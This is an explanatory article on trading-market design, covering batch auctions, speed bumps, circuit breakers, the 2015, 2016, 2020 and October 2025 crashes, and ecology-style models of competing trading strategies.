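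The London records end in 2015 and the Swedish ones in 2014, and more recent evidence on concentration is less direct. Virtu bought the company formed by Knight and Getco in 2017. Citadel Securities, a market maker and sister company of the hedge fund Citadel, accounts for about 30% of American trading in share options, according to a court opinion that InvestmentNews describes in *Citadel loses SEC fight as appeals court upholds IEX options trading speedbump* (2026). That is a very large share, but market makers can also grow through customer relationships and size, so it is weak evidence of how much speed contributed.

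### Auctions every tenth of a second

Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges replace one-at-a-time order processing with frequent batch auctions, which collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them at a single price. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) adds that when there are too many orders at that price to fill, traders share what is available in proportion to the size of their orders, so arriving first within the interval gives no advantage.

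Suppose the market maker in the earlier example is a tenth of a millisecond slower than its fastest rival. If a batch auction runs every 100 milliseconds, the delay matters only when the future's price jumps in the last tenth of a millisecond before an auction, which is true of one jump in a thousand. Even then, nine firms would bid for the same 1,000 shares and push the price up to about $100.05, so the market maker would lose almost nothing.

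A very short interval between batches lets the race continue, while a long one makes investors wait and leaves them unsure whether they have traded, which makes hedging harder. Batching by one exchange could also push costs onto the others. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* cites a model by Michael Brolley and David Cimon in which a delay on one exchange concentrates informed trading on the faster one.

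Economists also disagree about whether faster exchanges always make trading more expensive. The same paper cites Albert Menkveld and Marius Zoican, who find that a faster exchange lets market makers update their prices sooner but also exposes them to more sniping between ordinary orders. In their model, the gap between buying and selling prices widens only when news is frequent compared with ordinary trading.

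The largest obstacle to batching may be that exchanges charge for space next to their computers and for the fastest data, and batching would make both less valuable. Budish, Robin Lee and John Shim argue that this is why established exchanges have not adopted it.

In a letter to the CFTC, Budish and colleagues also claimed that batching would probably make markets less prone to mini flash crashes, because market makers safe from sniping would offer more shares at each price. This argument follows from their model, but it concerns liquidity in ordinary conditions. A market maker that withdraws because it fears a general collapse would withdraw from a batch auction too.

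Some stock exchanges use batch auctions, but no major market adopted them to end the speed race. Several European exchanges run periodic auctions alongside continuous trading. These auctions grew after 2018, when new European rules capped trading on private venues that do not display orders. Much of the growth probably came from traders looking for a substitute for those venues, and it led ESMA to review whether the auctions were helping to set prices. Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders in batches every five seconds until March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. Batching can therefore work for a large market, but the periods before and after the switch are hard to compare because it came during the worst weeks of the Covid sell-off.

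### Delays of a few hundred microseconds

A speed bump is a deliberate delay to incoming orders. IEX, an American exchange, delays them by 350 microseconds by sending them through a 38-mile coil of fibre-optic cable. During the delay, IEX's software monitors other exchanges and cancels or reprices old quotes before the snipers' orders arrive. Without this software, the delay would not end the race, because cancellations and snipers' orders would all arrive 350 microseconds later in the same sequence.

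In 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced a more selective delay. It imposed a wait of a few milliseconds on orders that would trade immediately, but exempted certain orders from liquidity providers. Haoming Chen, Sean Foley and colleagues found in *The Value of a Millisecond* (2017) that liquidity providers on Alpha then avoided more losing trades, while trading costs rose on other Canadian exchanges. A speed bump can therefore protect the people who use it at the expense of the rest of the market.

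The same complaint went to court in the United States when Citadel Securities sued over the SEC's September 2025 approval of an options exchange with IEX's delay. Citadel argued that there was no real proof of latency arbitrage in options, and that other traders should not have to treat IEX's quotes as firm prices. According to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Challenge to IEX Options Venue Draws 11th Cir. Scrutiny* (2026), its lawyer, Eugene Scalia, told the judges that the rule "discriminated in favor of one sophisticated set of market participants". He had a point, since market makers are not small investors.

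On 29 May 2026 the appeals court rejected the challenge. Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Loses Challenge to SEC Approval of New Options Exchange* (2026) reports that the judges found substantial evidence that latency arbitrage harms the options market. But courts give the SEC wide latitude on such questions, and its evidence was largely letters from five options market makers, its own expertise and its experience of approving the same technology for shares. No one has published a count of races in options like the one from London. The ruling allows IEX to open the options exchange later in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Securities Loses Court Fight Over New IEX Options Venue* (2026).

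IEX's exchange handles only about 3% of American stock trading, perhaps because investors don't much value the protection of its speed bump, or because the brokers who choose where to send their orders have other priorities. That share is too small to show what would happen if most trading took place behind a speed bump.

Another proposal would have traders compete to go first by bidding for priority, which gives them less reason to build faster lines. *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (2025) examines such auctions using evidence from blockchain trading venues, where they are easier to introduce. If a sniper wins the auction, the market maker still loses its $40, but some of that money goes to the exchange, which could use it to reduce its fees.

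## Trading halts put to the test: 2015, 2016 and 2020, and a market without them in 2025

A circuit breaker pauses or limits trading once prices move past a set threshold, giving people the minutes they need to decide whether a falling price is real. IEX's speed bump holds an order back for only about a third of a millisecond, which gives another program time to correct a price. A circuit breaker also stops everyone, including traders who have done nothing wrong, whereas a kill switch would have stopped only Knight's router. American regulators rebuilt their circuit breakers after the Flash Crash, in which the E-mini began to recover seconds after a five-second pause.

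### The two American mechanisms

A market-wide circuit breaker halts trading in all US shares and share options when the S&P 500 falls far enough below its previous close. The exchanges set out the thresholds in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

| Fall since the previous close | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes, at most once a day and only before 3:25 p.m. |
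| 13% | The same again |
| 20% | Trading ends for the day, whatever the time |

These levels date from 2012. They replaced thresholds based on falls of 10%, 20% and 30% in the Dow Jones index, which were not triggered on 6 May 2010. The Dow fell only about 9% that afternoon, and the 10% rule stopped applying at 2:30 p.m., two minutes before the fund's program started selling.

The other mechanism covers one share at a time. Under the LULD Plan (short for "limit up-limit down"), a share can trade only within a band around its recent price:

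band = reference price ± (reference price × percentage)

The reference price is the average trade price over the previous five minutes. For shares above $3, the percentage is 5% for companies in the S&P 500 or Russell 1000 indexes and for some funds, and 10% for the rest. The 5% bands widen to 10% in the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

Suppose a large company's share opens at $40.00. Five percent of that is $2.00, so nobody can trade below $38.00 or above $42.00. If the five-minute average price then drops to $39.70, the band stays the same, because the reference price changes only when the new average differs from it by at least 1%. If the average drops to $39.40, the band moves to between $37.43 and $41.37.

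If sellers now undercut each other until the lowest offer is $37.43, the share enters a "limit state". Trading continues normally if, within 15 seconds, buyers take all the offers at that price or the sellers cancel them. Otherwise the exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute pause, which it can extend for another five minutes. Every other exchange must observe the pause.

Because the band follows the recent average, a share can lose 20% over a morning without a pause. The bands respond to sudden moves in one share, such as the one-cent trades of 2010, while the market-wide breaker responds to a large fall in the whole market since the day before, however gradual.

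### 24 August 2015: funds and shares priced apart

The new rules got their first serious test on Monday 24 August 2015, when worries about China's economy set off heavy selling around the world. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) reports that the SPY fund was down more than 5% before the market opened. The E-mini had also fallen by 5%, the most its exchange then allowed overnight, and stopped trading from 9:25 to 9:30. Traders therefore lost their main guide to the market's value for the last five minutes before the stock market opened.

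Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reprints the SEC's main figures, reports that SPY opened down 5.2% at 9:30, was down 7.8% by 9:35, and was back above its opening price by 9:40. Nasdaq opened its shares electronically on time. The New York Stock Exchange, which uses some manual steps on volatile days, had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 listings by 9:35.

The delay mattered most for exchange-traded funds, whose shares trade on an exchange like those of a company. Arbitrage normally keeps a fund's price close to the value of its holdings, but traders need prices for both, and that morning many of the shares the funds held had no opening price on their home exchange. Market makers could not be sure what the funds were worth or whether they could hedge them, and the quantity on offer near the best prices was more than 90% below normal.

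Many funds then fell much further than their holdings and hit their price bands. *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, from InvestmentNews, reports 1,278 trading halts that day, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products. By the time the companies' shares were trading, the fund holding them was often paused, so market makers still could not trade one against the other.

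The reopening rules prolonged the trouble. NYSE Arca, the exchange that lists most of these funds, reopened a halted fund through an auction and limited how far the auction price could be from the last price. Suppose a fund's holdings are worth $50 a share, but panic selling has pushed its price to $40 and triggered a pause. If the auction can move the price by at most 5%, the fund reopens at $42. Buyers push it to the top of its new band, $44.10, which triggers another pause. It reopens at about $46.30, climbs to $48.62 and pauses a third time. It can't reach $50 until the next auction, at least 15 minutes after the first pause began.

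The numbers are invented, but the record of halts fits the pattern. *US Equity Market Structure* (Novick, De Jesus and colleagues, 2015) counts 773 halts caused by rising prices and 505 caused by falling ones, so the rules interrupted the recovery more often than the fall. According to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says*, SEC staff also thought Arca's narrow limits had slowed the rebound and might have caused more delays.

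Novick and colleagues worked for BlackRock, the largest provider of exchange-traded funds, and had a reason to blame the exchanges rather than the funds. So did ICI, the American fund industry's association, which argued that the bands had halted trading uniformly but that the exchanges had not coordinated their rules for restarting it. The SEC staff agreed about Arca, which makes this part of the argument credible. But late openings do not explain everything. The main fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 also swung violently, although all Nasdaq shares had opened on time, and about 80% of exchange-traded products were never halted. A flood of sell orders into a thin market would have done considerable damage under any rules.

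The market-wide breaker never tripped that morning, though it arguably should have. The company that calculates the S&P 500 used prices from each share's home exchange, so any share that had not opened there still counted at Friday's close. If half of an index has dropped 10% and the other half has not opened, the index shows a fall of 5%. On 24 August the official S&P 500 never showed a fall of more than 5.2%, while the shares in SPY, at the latest prices from all exchanges, were down as much as 8%. A 15-minute halt would have spared some people from selling at the bottom, although prices began to recover within minutes without one.

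### January 2016: two closures in four days

China introduced its own market-wide circuit breaker on Monday 4 January 2016, and it tripped on its first day, as The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* notes. Under the rule, a 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On Monday, the index hit the 5% threshold in the early afternoon and the 7% threshold within minutes of the restart. On Thursday, it hit both within half an hour of the opening. The regulator suspended the rule that night.

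The thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had to do it quickly or hold the shares until the next day. In 2016 an SEC advisory subcommittee, quoted by the MWCB Working Group, said there was "some evidence" that selling in China intensified as the market approached the 7% threshold.

Something similar had happened in the United States on 27 October 1997, when the Dow fell 350 points, or 4.54%, and trading stopped for half an hour. After trading resumed, the index dropped another 200 points in 24 minutes and hit a second threshold that closed the market for the day. The industry concluded that the thresholds were too low, and that their closeness and the prospect of an early close may have added to the selling.

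China's experience is weaker evidence than it looks. Bad economic news and a falling currency were also pushing prices down, and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire. Chinese shares kept falling after the regulator dropped the breaker, and lost about a fifth of their value over the month. The breaker probably sped up the selling on those two days, but no one can observe how those days would have gone without it.

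### Time to think, or a reason to hurry

American regulators introduced circuit breakers in 1988, after the Dow fell 22.6% on 19 October 1987. Connault's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers* quotes their aim as providing "increased information flows and enhanced opportunity to assess information". Bruce Greenwald and Jeremy Stein made the argument more precise in a 1991 model, which the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy cites as one of the more favourable to circuit breakers because it allows traders to have different information.

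Greenwald and Stein start from the risk that traders do not know what price they will get. Suppose a value investor thinks a share is worth $100 and sees it at $90 in a collapsing market. By the time an order arrives, the price might be $84 or $97, and the investor cannot tell whether others have spotted the same bargain. Many such investors stay away, so sellers find few buyers and the price drops further. If trading halts and then reopens with an auction, each buyer can set a maximum price, and all trades happen at a single price. If prices fell for lack of buyers, they should recover once buyers have had time to arrive.

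The opposing argument is that traders change their behaviour before the halt. Someone who has to sell today has good reason to sell immediately if the market is down 6% and a halt takes effect at 7%. Those sales push the price closer to the threshold, which gives other sellers more reason to hurry. Economists call this the magnet effect.

According to MIT Sloan, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, models the same market with and without a circuit breaker, so that any difference comes from the breaker. The investors in the model disagree about what shares are worth, and the more optimistic ones borrow to buy more. During a halt, they cannot sell shares to repay their loans.

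The optimists therefore cut their borrowing as the threshold gets closer. Their buying had been holding prices up, so prices drift toward what the pessimists are willing to pay. In the model, a breaker generally lowers share prices even before it trips. It also makes prices more volatile and a fall to the threshold more likely than it would be without a breaker.

The two theories are compatible. In Greenwald and Stein's model, buyers stay away because they lack information, which a halt can supply. Chen and his co-authors leave that out and focus on the harm of being unable to trade. Which effect is larger should depend on how much traders have borrowed and how long they expect the halt to last. A 15-minute halt is a nuisance to most sellers, but a closure until the next morning can ruin a leveraged one. If so, the magnet effect should be strongest near a threshold that ends the trading day,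 as the last thresholds did in 1997 and in China.

### March 2020: four halts in eight trading days

The US market-wide circuit breaker (MWCB) halted trading during the Covid-19 sell-off, for the first time since 1997. The figures come from the MWCB Working Group's report, and percentages are measured from the previous day's close.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
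| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The halt procedures worked. The exchanges halted more than 9,000 securities on time, and every S&P 500 company was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. On 16 March the breaker tripped one second after the opening, before most S&P 500 companies had opened on their home exchanges. The index therefore cannot have been using old closing prices, as it had in 2015.

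It is harder to say whether the halts calmed the market. The MWCB Working Group found that prices were more volatile than usual before each halt, and that soon after trading resumed, volatility fell to the level of other days that spring. But prices are usually most volatile just after the opening, and three of the four halts came in the first six minutes, so some of that fall would have happened anyway. The exchanges were also evaluating their own system, with help from trading firms that had a stake in it.

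The group saw no magnet effect at 7% or 13%. On 11 March the index fell 6.07% and turned back before reaching 7%, and on 16 March it fell 12.18% and did not reach 13%. If the thresholds attracted prices, both falls would probably have gone a little further. This argument is reasonable but rests on only two observations. The three morning halts are weak evidence on whether traders rush to sell before a halt, because the bad news had arrived overnight and sellers had at most a few minutes to react to the approaching threshold. Of the four halts, only the one on 18 March left time for a magnet effect to develop, as the decline began around 10:45 and took more than two hours to reach 7%.

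The evidence from more detailed data is mixed. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices fell faster as they neared the threshold, as the magnet theory predicts. The World Federation of Exchanges (WFE) examined individual trades and quotes and found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts, and that afterwards returns were steadier and prices reflected information better. Both findings about the approach to the threshold could be correct. If buyers withdraw their bids when a halt is near, each sale moves the price further, and the fall speeds up without anyone rushing to sell. The WFE has more direct evidence of what traders did, but its members run the halts.

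Chen asked whether the market needed to stop so often during a major fundamental shock. On three of the four days the index closed more than 7% down, so most of the fall lasted. Prices should stay down when the bad news is true, so the closing price is a poor way to judge a halt. A better test would compare prices on those mornings with the path they would have taken without a breaker, which nobody can observe. The 20% threshold, where the magnet effect should be strongest, has never been tested.

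### 10 October 2025: winners closed by force

At 4:50 p.m. New York time on Friday 10 October 2025, after American stock exchanges had closed, Donald Trump threatened a 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Cryptocurrencies trade around the clock, so they took most of the shock. *Anatomy of a crypto meltdown* (White, 2025) reports that bitcoin lost about 10% within minutes and that the median token fell about 54%. According to FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025), more than $19 billion of leveraged positions were forcibly closed in roughly a day. Amberdata's *How $3.21B Vanished in 60 Seconds* counts only $9.89 billion over 14 hours, with 70% of it in 40 minutes. No official total exists, but by either count the selling was concentrated in a very short period.

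Most of the leverage was in perpetual futures, contracts that track a coin's price and never expire. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) gives leverage limits of up to 125 for these contracts, compared with 10 to 15 for index futures in Chicago. At 125, a 0.8% move against the trader wipes out their capital. An exchange cannot wait for such a customer to answer a margin call, so it runs a liquidation engine, a program that takes over a failing position and sells it.

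Suppose a trader puts up $1,000 and buys $10,000 of bitcoin futures. If the price falls 9%, only $100 is left, and the engine starts to sell. If it sells everything before the fall reaches 10%, the trader's money covers the loss. If the price has already fallen 12% when the sale goes through, the loss is $1,200. The exchange owes that much to whoever bet on a fall, but it has collected only $1,000.

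The engine's selling pushes the price down and brings other accounts to their limits, as happened in August 2007, but here it takes seconds and no manager decides anything. Exchanges keep insurance funds to cover shortfalls like the missing $200. Binance, the largest exchange, used about $188 million of its fund that day, according to White.

When the fund is not enough, the exchange turns to auto-deleveraging, which forcibly closes the positions of traders who have profited from the fall, at a price that the losers' remaining money can cover. Exchanges handling well over 95% of the volume rank traders by their profit multiplied by their leverage to decide whose positions to close first, using a formula that the crypto exchange BitMEX introduced in 2016.

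Many of the winners had not bet on a fall. A market maker might own $10,000 of bitcoin, which it needs for trading with customers, and hold a $10,000 short position in futures as a hedge. If the price falls 20%, the coins lose $2,000 and the hedge gains $2,000. The formula counts only the futures, and ranks the account highly if the market maker used a lot of leverage to save capital. The exchange then closes the hedge, leaving the market maker with $8,000 of coins in a falling market. Another 10% fall costs it $800. It can sell the coins, which adds to the selling, or stop offering to buy more.

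BitMEX (2026) argues that this happened widely, and that professional market makers cut liquidity after exchanges broke their hedges. The Defiant's *Crypto Derivatives Market Reset After Oct 10 Crash* reports BitMEX's view that market makers lost more than small investors. *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026) estimates that at the peak 73% of tokens on Hyperliquid, a newer exchange, had fewer than three effective liquidity providers.

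The sequence is less certain than BitMEX suggests. Market makers had reasons to leave as soon as prices collapsed, and White cites a report that order books thinned by more than 80% within minutes. Forced closing also helps in one respect, because the exchange matches the loser's position directly with the winner's instead of selling it in the open market. AMBCrypto reports that Binance blamed economic shocks and risk controls across the market rather than any failure of the exchanges. Binance has an interest in that explanation, and BitMEX, as a competitor, has its own interest in the answer.

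Hyperliquid publishes its liquidation rules and carries them out on a ledger that anyone can read, as *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) notes. Chitra used the data to examine $2.1 billion of positions that Hyperliquid closed in 12 minutes. He compared its formula with simpler ones that took only enough from profitable traders to cover the shortfall, and estimates that traders unnecessarily lost between $45.0 million and $51.7 million of profit. *Slippage-at-Risk* cites an "8×" overshoot for the same event, but its own figures, $704.6 million taken to cover $304.5 million, give a ratio of 2.3. All these calculations replay recorded positions, so they cannot show how traders would have behaved under a different formula.

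White and FTI Consulting point to the lack of automatic halts. A pause would have let some customers add money and some market makers return, but it would also have stopped the liquidation engines from selling. If trading had stopped with bitcoin down 7% and resumed with it down 12%, the account in the example would still have been $200 short, and so would every account like it. Futures exchanges in Chicago can halt more safely because customers borrow less and the brokers that belong to the clearing house cover the losses their customers cannot pay. Halts would probably have done little for crypto without lower leverage.

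### Choosing the threshold, scope and restart

The threshold matters less than how far it is from the next one, and whether crossing it closes the market for the day. The exchanges set the first American threshold in Dow points, equal to a fall of 12% in 1988. By January 1997 the Dow had risen so much that even a larger number of points equalled a fall of only about 5%. After the halt that October the exchanges switched to percentages, starting at 10%, and after the Flash Crash they lowered the first threshold to 7%. Both changes were mainly responses to the latest accident. Four halts are too few to show that 7% is better than 10%. In the two cases where a halt quickly led to a second one, in 1997 and 2016, the thresholds were at most about three percentage points apart, and the second halt closed the market for the day. Measurement deserves equal care, since the 2015 breaker had a sensible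 threshold but relied on faulty measurement.

A halt should also cover every instrument that traders use to hedge the ones it stops. Price bands don't do this when they stop trading in a fund while its holdings keep trading. Auto-deleveraging is worse, because it closes one half of a hedged position and leaves the other open. The market-wide breaker does much better, because it stops shares and about 900,000 options contracts together. But a narrow pause is enough when a single share collapses because of a typing error.

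Even a market-wide halt may not stop all related trading at once. In March 2020 the Chicago exchange learned of the halt on a conference call and stopped its futures manually about a minute after shares stopped. Some 4,400 contracts traded in that minute. Options exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 late trades. Before three of the four halts, futures had also reached their 5% overnight limit, so they could not fall further while shares kept falling. The Chicago exchange has since raised the limit to 7%, and after a halt it now restarts futures five minutes before shares to give investors a current price.

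Crypto exchanges had no such arrangements. USDe, a token designed to be worth one dollar, fell to about 65 cents on Binance while staying close to a dollar elsewhere. Binance valued customers' collateral at its own price, so it liquidated positions that would have stayed open at other exchanges' prices. It later paid $283 million to compensate customers for such errors. Valuing collateral at a price shared across exchanges would have prevented those losses without stopping trade.

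The rules for reopening have the best evidence behind them, because exchanges changed them between the crises of 2015 and 2020. After August 2015, NYSE set out plans to widen the price limits on its reopening auctions and to extend a halt when buy and sell orders were badly out of balance. By March 2020, NYSE Arca and another exchange, Cboe BZX, briefly extended a fund's halt if its reopening price would otherwise be outside the limits. Nasdaq had no such rule. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (MWCB) Working Group found that funds on exchanges with the rule were less likely to pause again within five or 30 minutes of reopening. The exchanges list different funds, which may explain part of the difference. Nasdaq has since adopted the rule.

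## Models that treat trading strategies as populations of species

How fragile a market is depends partly on which strategies are in it and how much money follows each one, and that mix takes years to change. Since the 1990s, a small group of researchers has studied this mix with methods that biologists developed for plants and animals that live off one another. Their approach, market ecology, treats each strategy as a species and the money invested in it as its population. According to FMG (2023), a set of slides from the Financial Markets Group at the London School of Economics, this view is useful wherever many clearly distinct agents interact strongly. Trading algorithms meet these conditions because each one is highly specialized and many profit from other algorithms' trades.

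### Farmer's equations

J. Doyne Farmer, a physicist who co-founded a trading firm called Prediction Company, put the idea in mathematical form. *Market force, ecology and evolution* (Farmer 2002) describes market inefficiencies, meaning price patterns that somebody can predict and profit from, as the food of trading strategies. A strategy that finds such a pattern earns money, and its population grows as its managers reinvest the profits and attract new investors. The larger population then eats more of the pattern.

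To turn this into equations, Farmer needed a rule linking orders to prices. In the version he derives in the preprint of 2000, a market maker fills every order and moves the price according to

log P(t+1) − log P(t) = ω / λ

Here P is the price, ω is the amount by which buying exceeds selling, and λ is the market's liquidity. If λ is $1 billion, net buying of $10 million raises the price by about 1%.

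Suppose a share rises an average of 1% every Tuesday for no good reason, and a fund buys on Monday to sell on Tuesday. The fund's buying pushes up Monday's price, which shrinks its gain on Tuesday.

| Money invested on Monday | Average rise left on Tuesday | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.8% | $16,000 |
| $5 million | 0.5% | $25,000 |
| $8 million | 0.2% | $16,000 |
| $10 million | 0% | $0 |

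Farmer calls the size with the highest profit, here $5 million, the strategy's carrying capacity. At that size the fund has removed half of the pattern, and removing more would reduce its profit. A fund that misjudges its own impact and keeps reinvesting grows to $10 million, where it earns nothing and the whole rise happens on Monday instead. Farmer thought such misjudgements were common because even the best traders could easily misjudge a strategy's profitability by a factor of two.

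If nine funds find the same pattern and each picks the size that is best for itself, each invests $1 million. Only a tenth of the pattern survives, and each fund earns $1,000 a week. (Farmer's printed formula would leave a ninth, but his profit equation gives a tenth.) If the nine had agreed to invest a total of $5 million, each would have earned about $2,800 a week. As with the firms that kept buying faster lines to Chicago, each fund does what is best for itself and all of them end up earning less than if they had cooperated.

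Farmer also worked out which strategies profit from which. The average profit that strategy j makes because of strategy i is proportional to

G(ij) = σ(i) × σ(j) × [ρ(1) − ρ(0)]

The σ terms measure how much each strategy's position varies. ρ(1) is the correlation between j's position and the position i takes one step later, and ρ(0) is the correlation between their positions at the same moment. A strategy therefore makes money by taking positions before others take them and loses money by taking the same positions at the same time. Two funds that follow the same rule always reduce each other's profits. Farmer shows that this is true even of trend followers, though many people believe they gain when others use the same rule.

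If funds reinvest their profits slowly, the capital c(j) behind each strategy changes at a rate that depends on the capital behind all the others:

dc(j)/dt = c(j) × [m(j) + Σ g(ij) × c(i)]

The term m(j) covers income from sources other than trading, such as dividends, and g(ij) is the profit that j earns from i per unit of capital. This version, which ecologists know as the generalized Lotka–Volterra equations, leaves out a scale factor and the arrival of new investors. In the best-known solutions, predator and prey numbers rise and fall in endless cycles.

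As a group, the traders in Farmer's model lose money to the market maker, so the market needs money from outside to keep going. Some of it comes from people who trade for reasons other than profit, such as reducing risk or raising cash to spend. Farmer compares them to plants, which bring energy into an ecosystem, and compares speculators to animals. He says the analogy is limited because nothing in nature resembles a price, which everyone sees almost at once. People also invent strategies deliberately and combine parts of existing ones, whereas species change through random mutation and rarely interbreed.

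### Lo's adaptive markets hypothesis

In *The Adaptive Markets Hypothesis* (2004), Andrew Lo, who later studied the quant losses of August 2007 with Khandani, drew on biology to reconcile economists who think markets are efficient with psychologists who find that investors behave irrationally. Lo argues that loss aversion, overconfidence and similar biases are rules of thumb that people use to adapt to a changing environment, so a rule that worked in one period can look foolish in the next.

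In an interview with Jaye (2017), Lo reduced the hypothesis to five statements: people act in their own interest; they make mistakes; they learn and innovate as a result; natural selection operates on people, institutions and markets; and this process determines how markets behave. *Adaptive Markets and the New World Order* (Lo, 2012) again describes investors as intelligent but fallible.

Farmer treats strategies as species, which requires no assumptions about psychology, and his equations quantify how much one strategy gains from another. Lo starts from people who learn, and he called his framework qualitative. It fits a market that is efficient in one decade and not in the next, but it also fits most other histories, so it is hard to refute. The rest of this section mostly covers models that build on Farmer's approach, because simulations or trading records could contradict their predictions.

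### A market with three strategies

In *The virtues and vices of equilibrium and the future of financial economics* (2008), Farmer and John Geanakoplos asked whether changes in a market's ecology affect how volatile its prices are. In *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction* (2020), Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer answered the question for a simulated market with one share, one bond and three strategies.

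The value investors judge the share by its past dividends, and the trend followers look only at its two latest prices. The noise traders represent amateurs who trade mostly for personal reasons. They start from the value investors' estimate but multiply it by a random factor that drifts above and below one, so they can misprice the share for years.

Each strategy turns its view into a signal φ:

- value investors: φ = log₂(estimated value / price)
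- noise traders: φ = log₂(random factor × estimated value / price)
- trend followers: φ = log₂(latest price / the price before it)

The paper prints the trend followers' two prices in the opposite order, which would make them sell after a rise, but its text describes the rule given here. The signal then sets how much of its wealth the strategy wants to hold in the share:

holding / wealth = L × [tanh(c × φ) + ½]

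L is the strategy's leverage limit and c is how strongly it reacts to its signal. Because tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, even an extreme signal produces a limited order. Suppose noise traders have $100 million and think a share priced at $50 is worth $52. With L = 1 and c = 5, they want 78% of their wealth in the share, or about 1.55 million shares. At $52 they would want only half of their wealth in it.

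Every strategy's demand depends on the price, and the number of shares is fixed. Each day the program searches for the price at which the three demands add up to the supply. Economists call this market clearing, and it replaces Farmer's rule, which had assumed that a given amount of buying always moves the price equally far. Each strategy's wealth W then changes with its return π:

W(t+1) = [1 + f × π(t)] × W(t)

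With f equal to 1, a strategy that earns 1% on $100 million has $101 million the next day. With f equal to 3, it has $103 million, because outside investors have responded to the gain by adding $2 million.

Scholl and colleagues took several settings from market data. One step is roughly a trading day, the bond pays 1% a year, investors require a 2% annual return from the share, and dividends vary by 6% a year. The random factor has a volatility of 12%, which makes prices swing more than dividends justify, as they do in real markets. Their text gives dividend growth as 2% a year, but their table gives 1%. Only 1% makes sense, because their formula gives a share an infinite value if its dividends grow as fast as the required return.

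Scholl and colleagues set other parameters by judgement, including a leverage limit of 8 for value investors and 1 for the other two strategies. They chose the parameters partly so that each strategy would be profitable at some mix of wealth, so the survival of all three is partly a design choice. The interesting results concern how the strategies affect one another.

### Density dependence

Ecologists call a system density dependent when its behaviour depends on the size of each population. To test for this, Scholl and colleagues switched off reinvestment, fixed each strategy's wealth, and measured average returns over many long runs. They repeated this across the full range of wealth mixes.

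Each strategy earns its highest returns when it is small, and the returns of value investors and trend followers fall steadily as their own wealth grows. Value investors also earn much more when there are many noise traders, because they profit from those traders' mistakes. Trend followers profit from a pattern in dividends, which are slightly predictable from their own past in the model. The value investors' formula does not account for this, so the share's recent price moves still help a little to predict the next one. When trend followers hold most of the money, prices become unstable and no strategy consistently does best.

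### The community matrix

A table that ecologists call the community matrix summarizes these relations. Each entry is the change in one strategy's average return when another strategy's wealth grows:

G(ij) = ∂π(i) / ∂w(j)

Here π(i) is the return of strategy i and w(j) is the share of total wealth that follows strategy j. The order of the indices is the reverse of Farmer's.

| Effect of B's growth on A | Effect of A's growth on B | Relation |
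|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative | Competition |
| Positive | Negative | A is the predator and B the prey |
| Positive | Positive | Mutualism |

The following two-strategy market is invented for illustration. Let V be the money that value investors have and T the money that trend followers have, both in billions of dollars. Suppose their annual returns in percent are

value investors: 5 − 2V − T

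trend followers: 1 + 2V − 3T

The community matrix consists of the four numbers in front of V and T. The −2 and −3 measure crowding, the fall in each strategy's return as it grows. The −1 means that trend followers reduce value investors' returns, and the +2 means that value investors raise trend followers' returns, so the trend followers are predators. With V at 1 and T at 0.5, value investors earn 2.5% and trend followers earn 1.5%. If the better return draws another $250 million into value investing, both strategies earn 2%, and investors have no reason to move money between them. The two strategies would be mutualists if the −1 were a +1, or competitors if the +2 were instead a −2.

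In this example the matrix stays the same however wealth is divided among the strategies, as Farmer's Lotka–Volterra equations also assume. In the simulated market, the matrix depends on how wealth is divided. Here it is when all three strategies earn the same, with noise traders holding 43% of the wealth, value investors 34% and trend followers 23%.

| Return of | Growth in noise traders | Growth in value investors | Growth in trend followers |
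|---|---|---|---|
| Noise traders | −0.89% | +0.89% | +0.82% |
| Value investors | +26.6% | −10.6% | +22.4% |
| Trend followers | +11.1% | +15.2% | −19.3% |

Each entry is the change in annual return for a 100-percentage-point change in wealth share. If trend followers' share of the market's wealth rises by one percentage point, their annual return falls by about 0.19 points. Trend followers' returns fall fastest as their own share grows, while the returns of noise traders, who mostly trade at random, barely change with any group's share.

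Every off-diagonal entry is positive, so each strategy gains when either of the others grows. This result at first surprised Scholl and colleagues, who highlight it in the abstract of the published version, *How market ecology explains market malfunction* (2021). Their explanation is that no strategy has an advantage at this mix, so extra money in one creates a mispricing that the other two can exploit. They do not know whether this would hold with more strategies.

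The relations change when value investors dominate, with 55% of the wealth against 26% for noise traders and 19% for trend followers.

| Return of | Growth in noise traders | Growth in value investors | Growth in trend followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise traders | −0.46% | +0.40% | +0.36% |
| Value investors | +8.94% | −0.77% | −1.89% |
| Trend followers | +6.81% | +6.87% | −9.65% |

Trend followers now take money from value investors and gain when value investors grow. The two strategies were mutualists and have become predator and prey, although neither changed its trading rule. A measurement of the relation between two strategies in one year could therefore be wrong the next.

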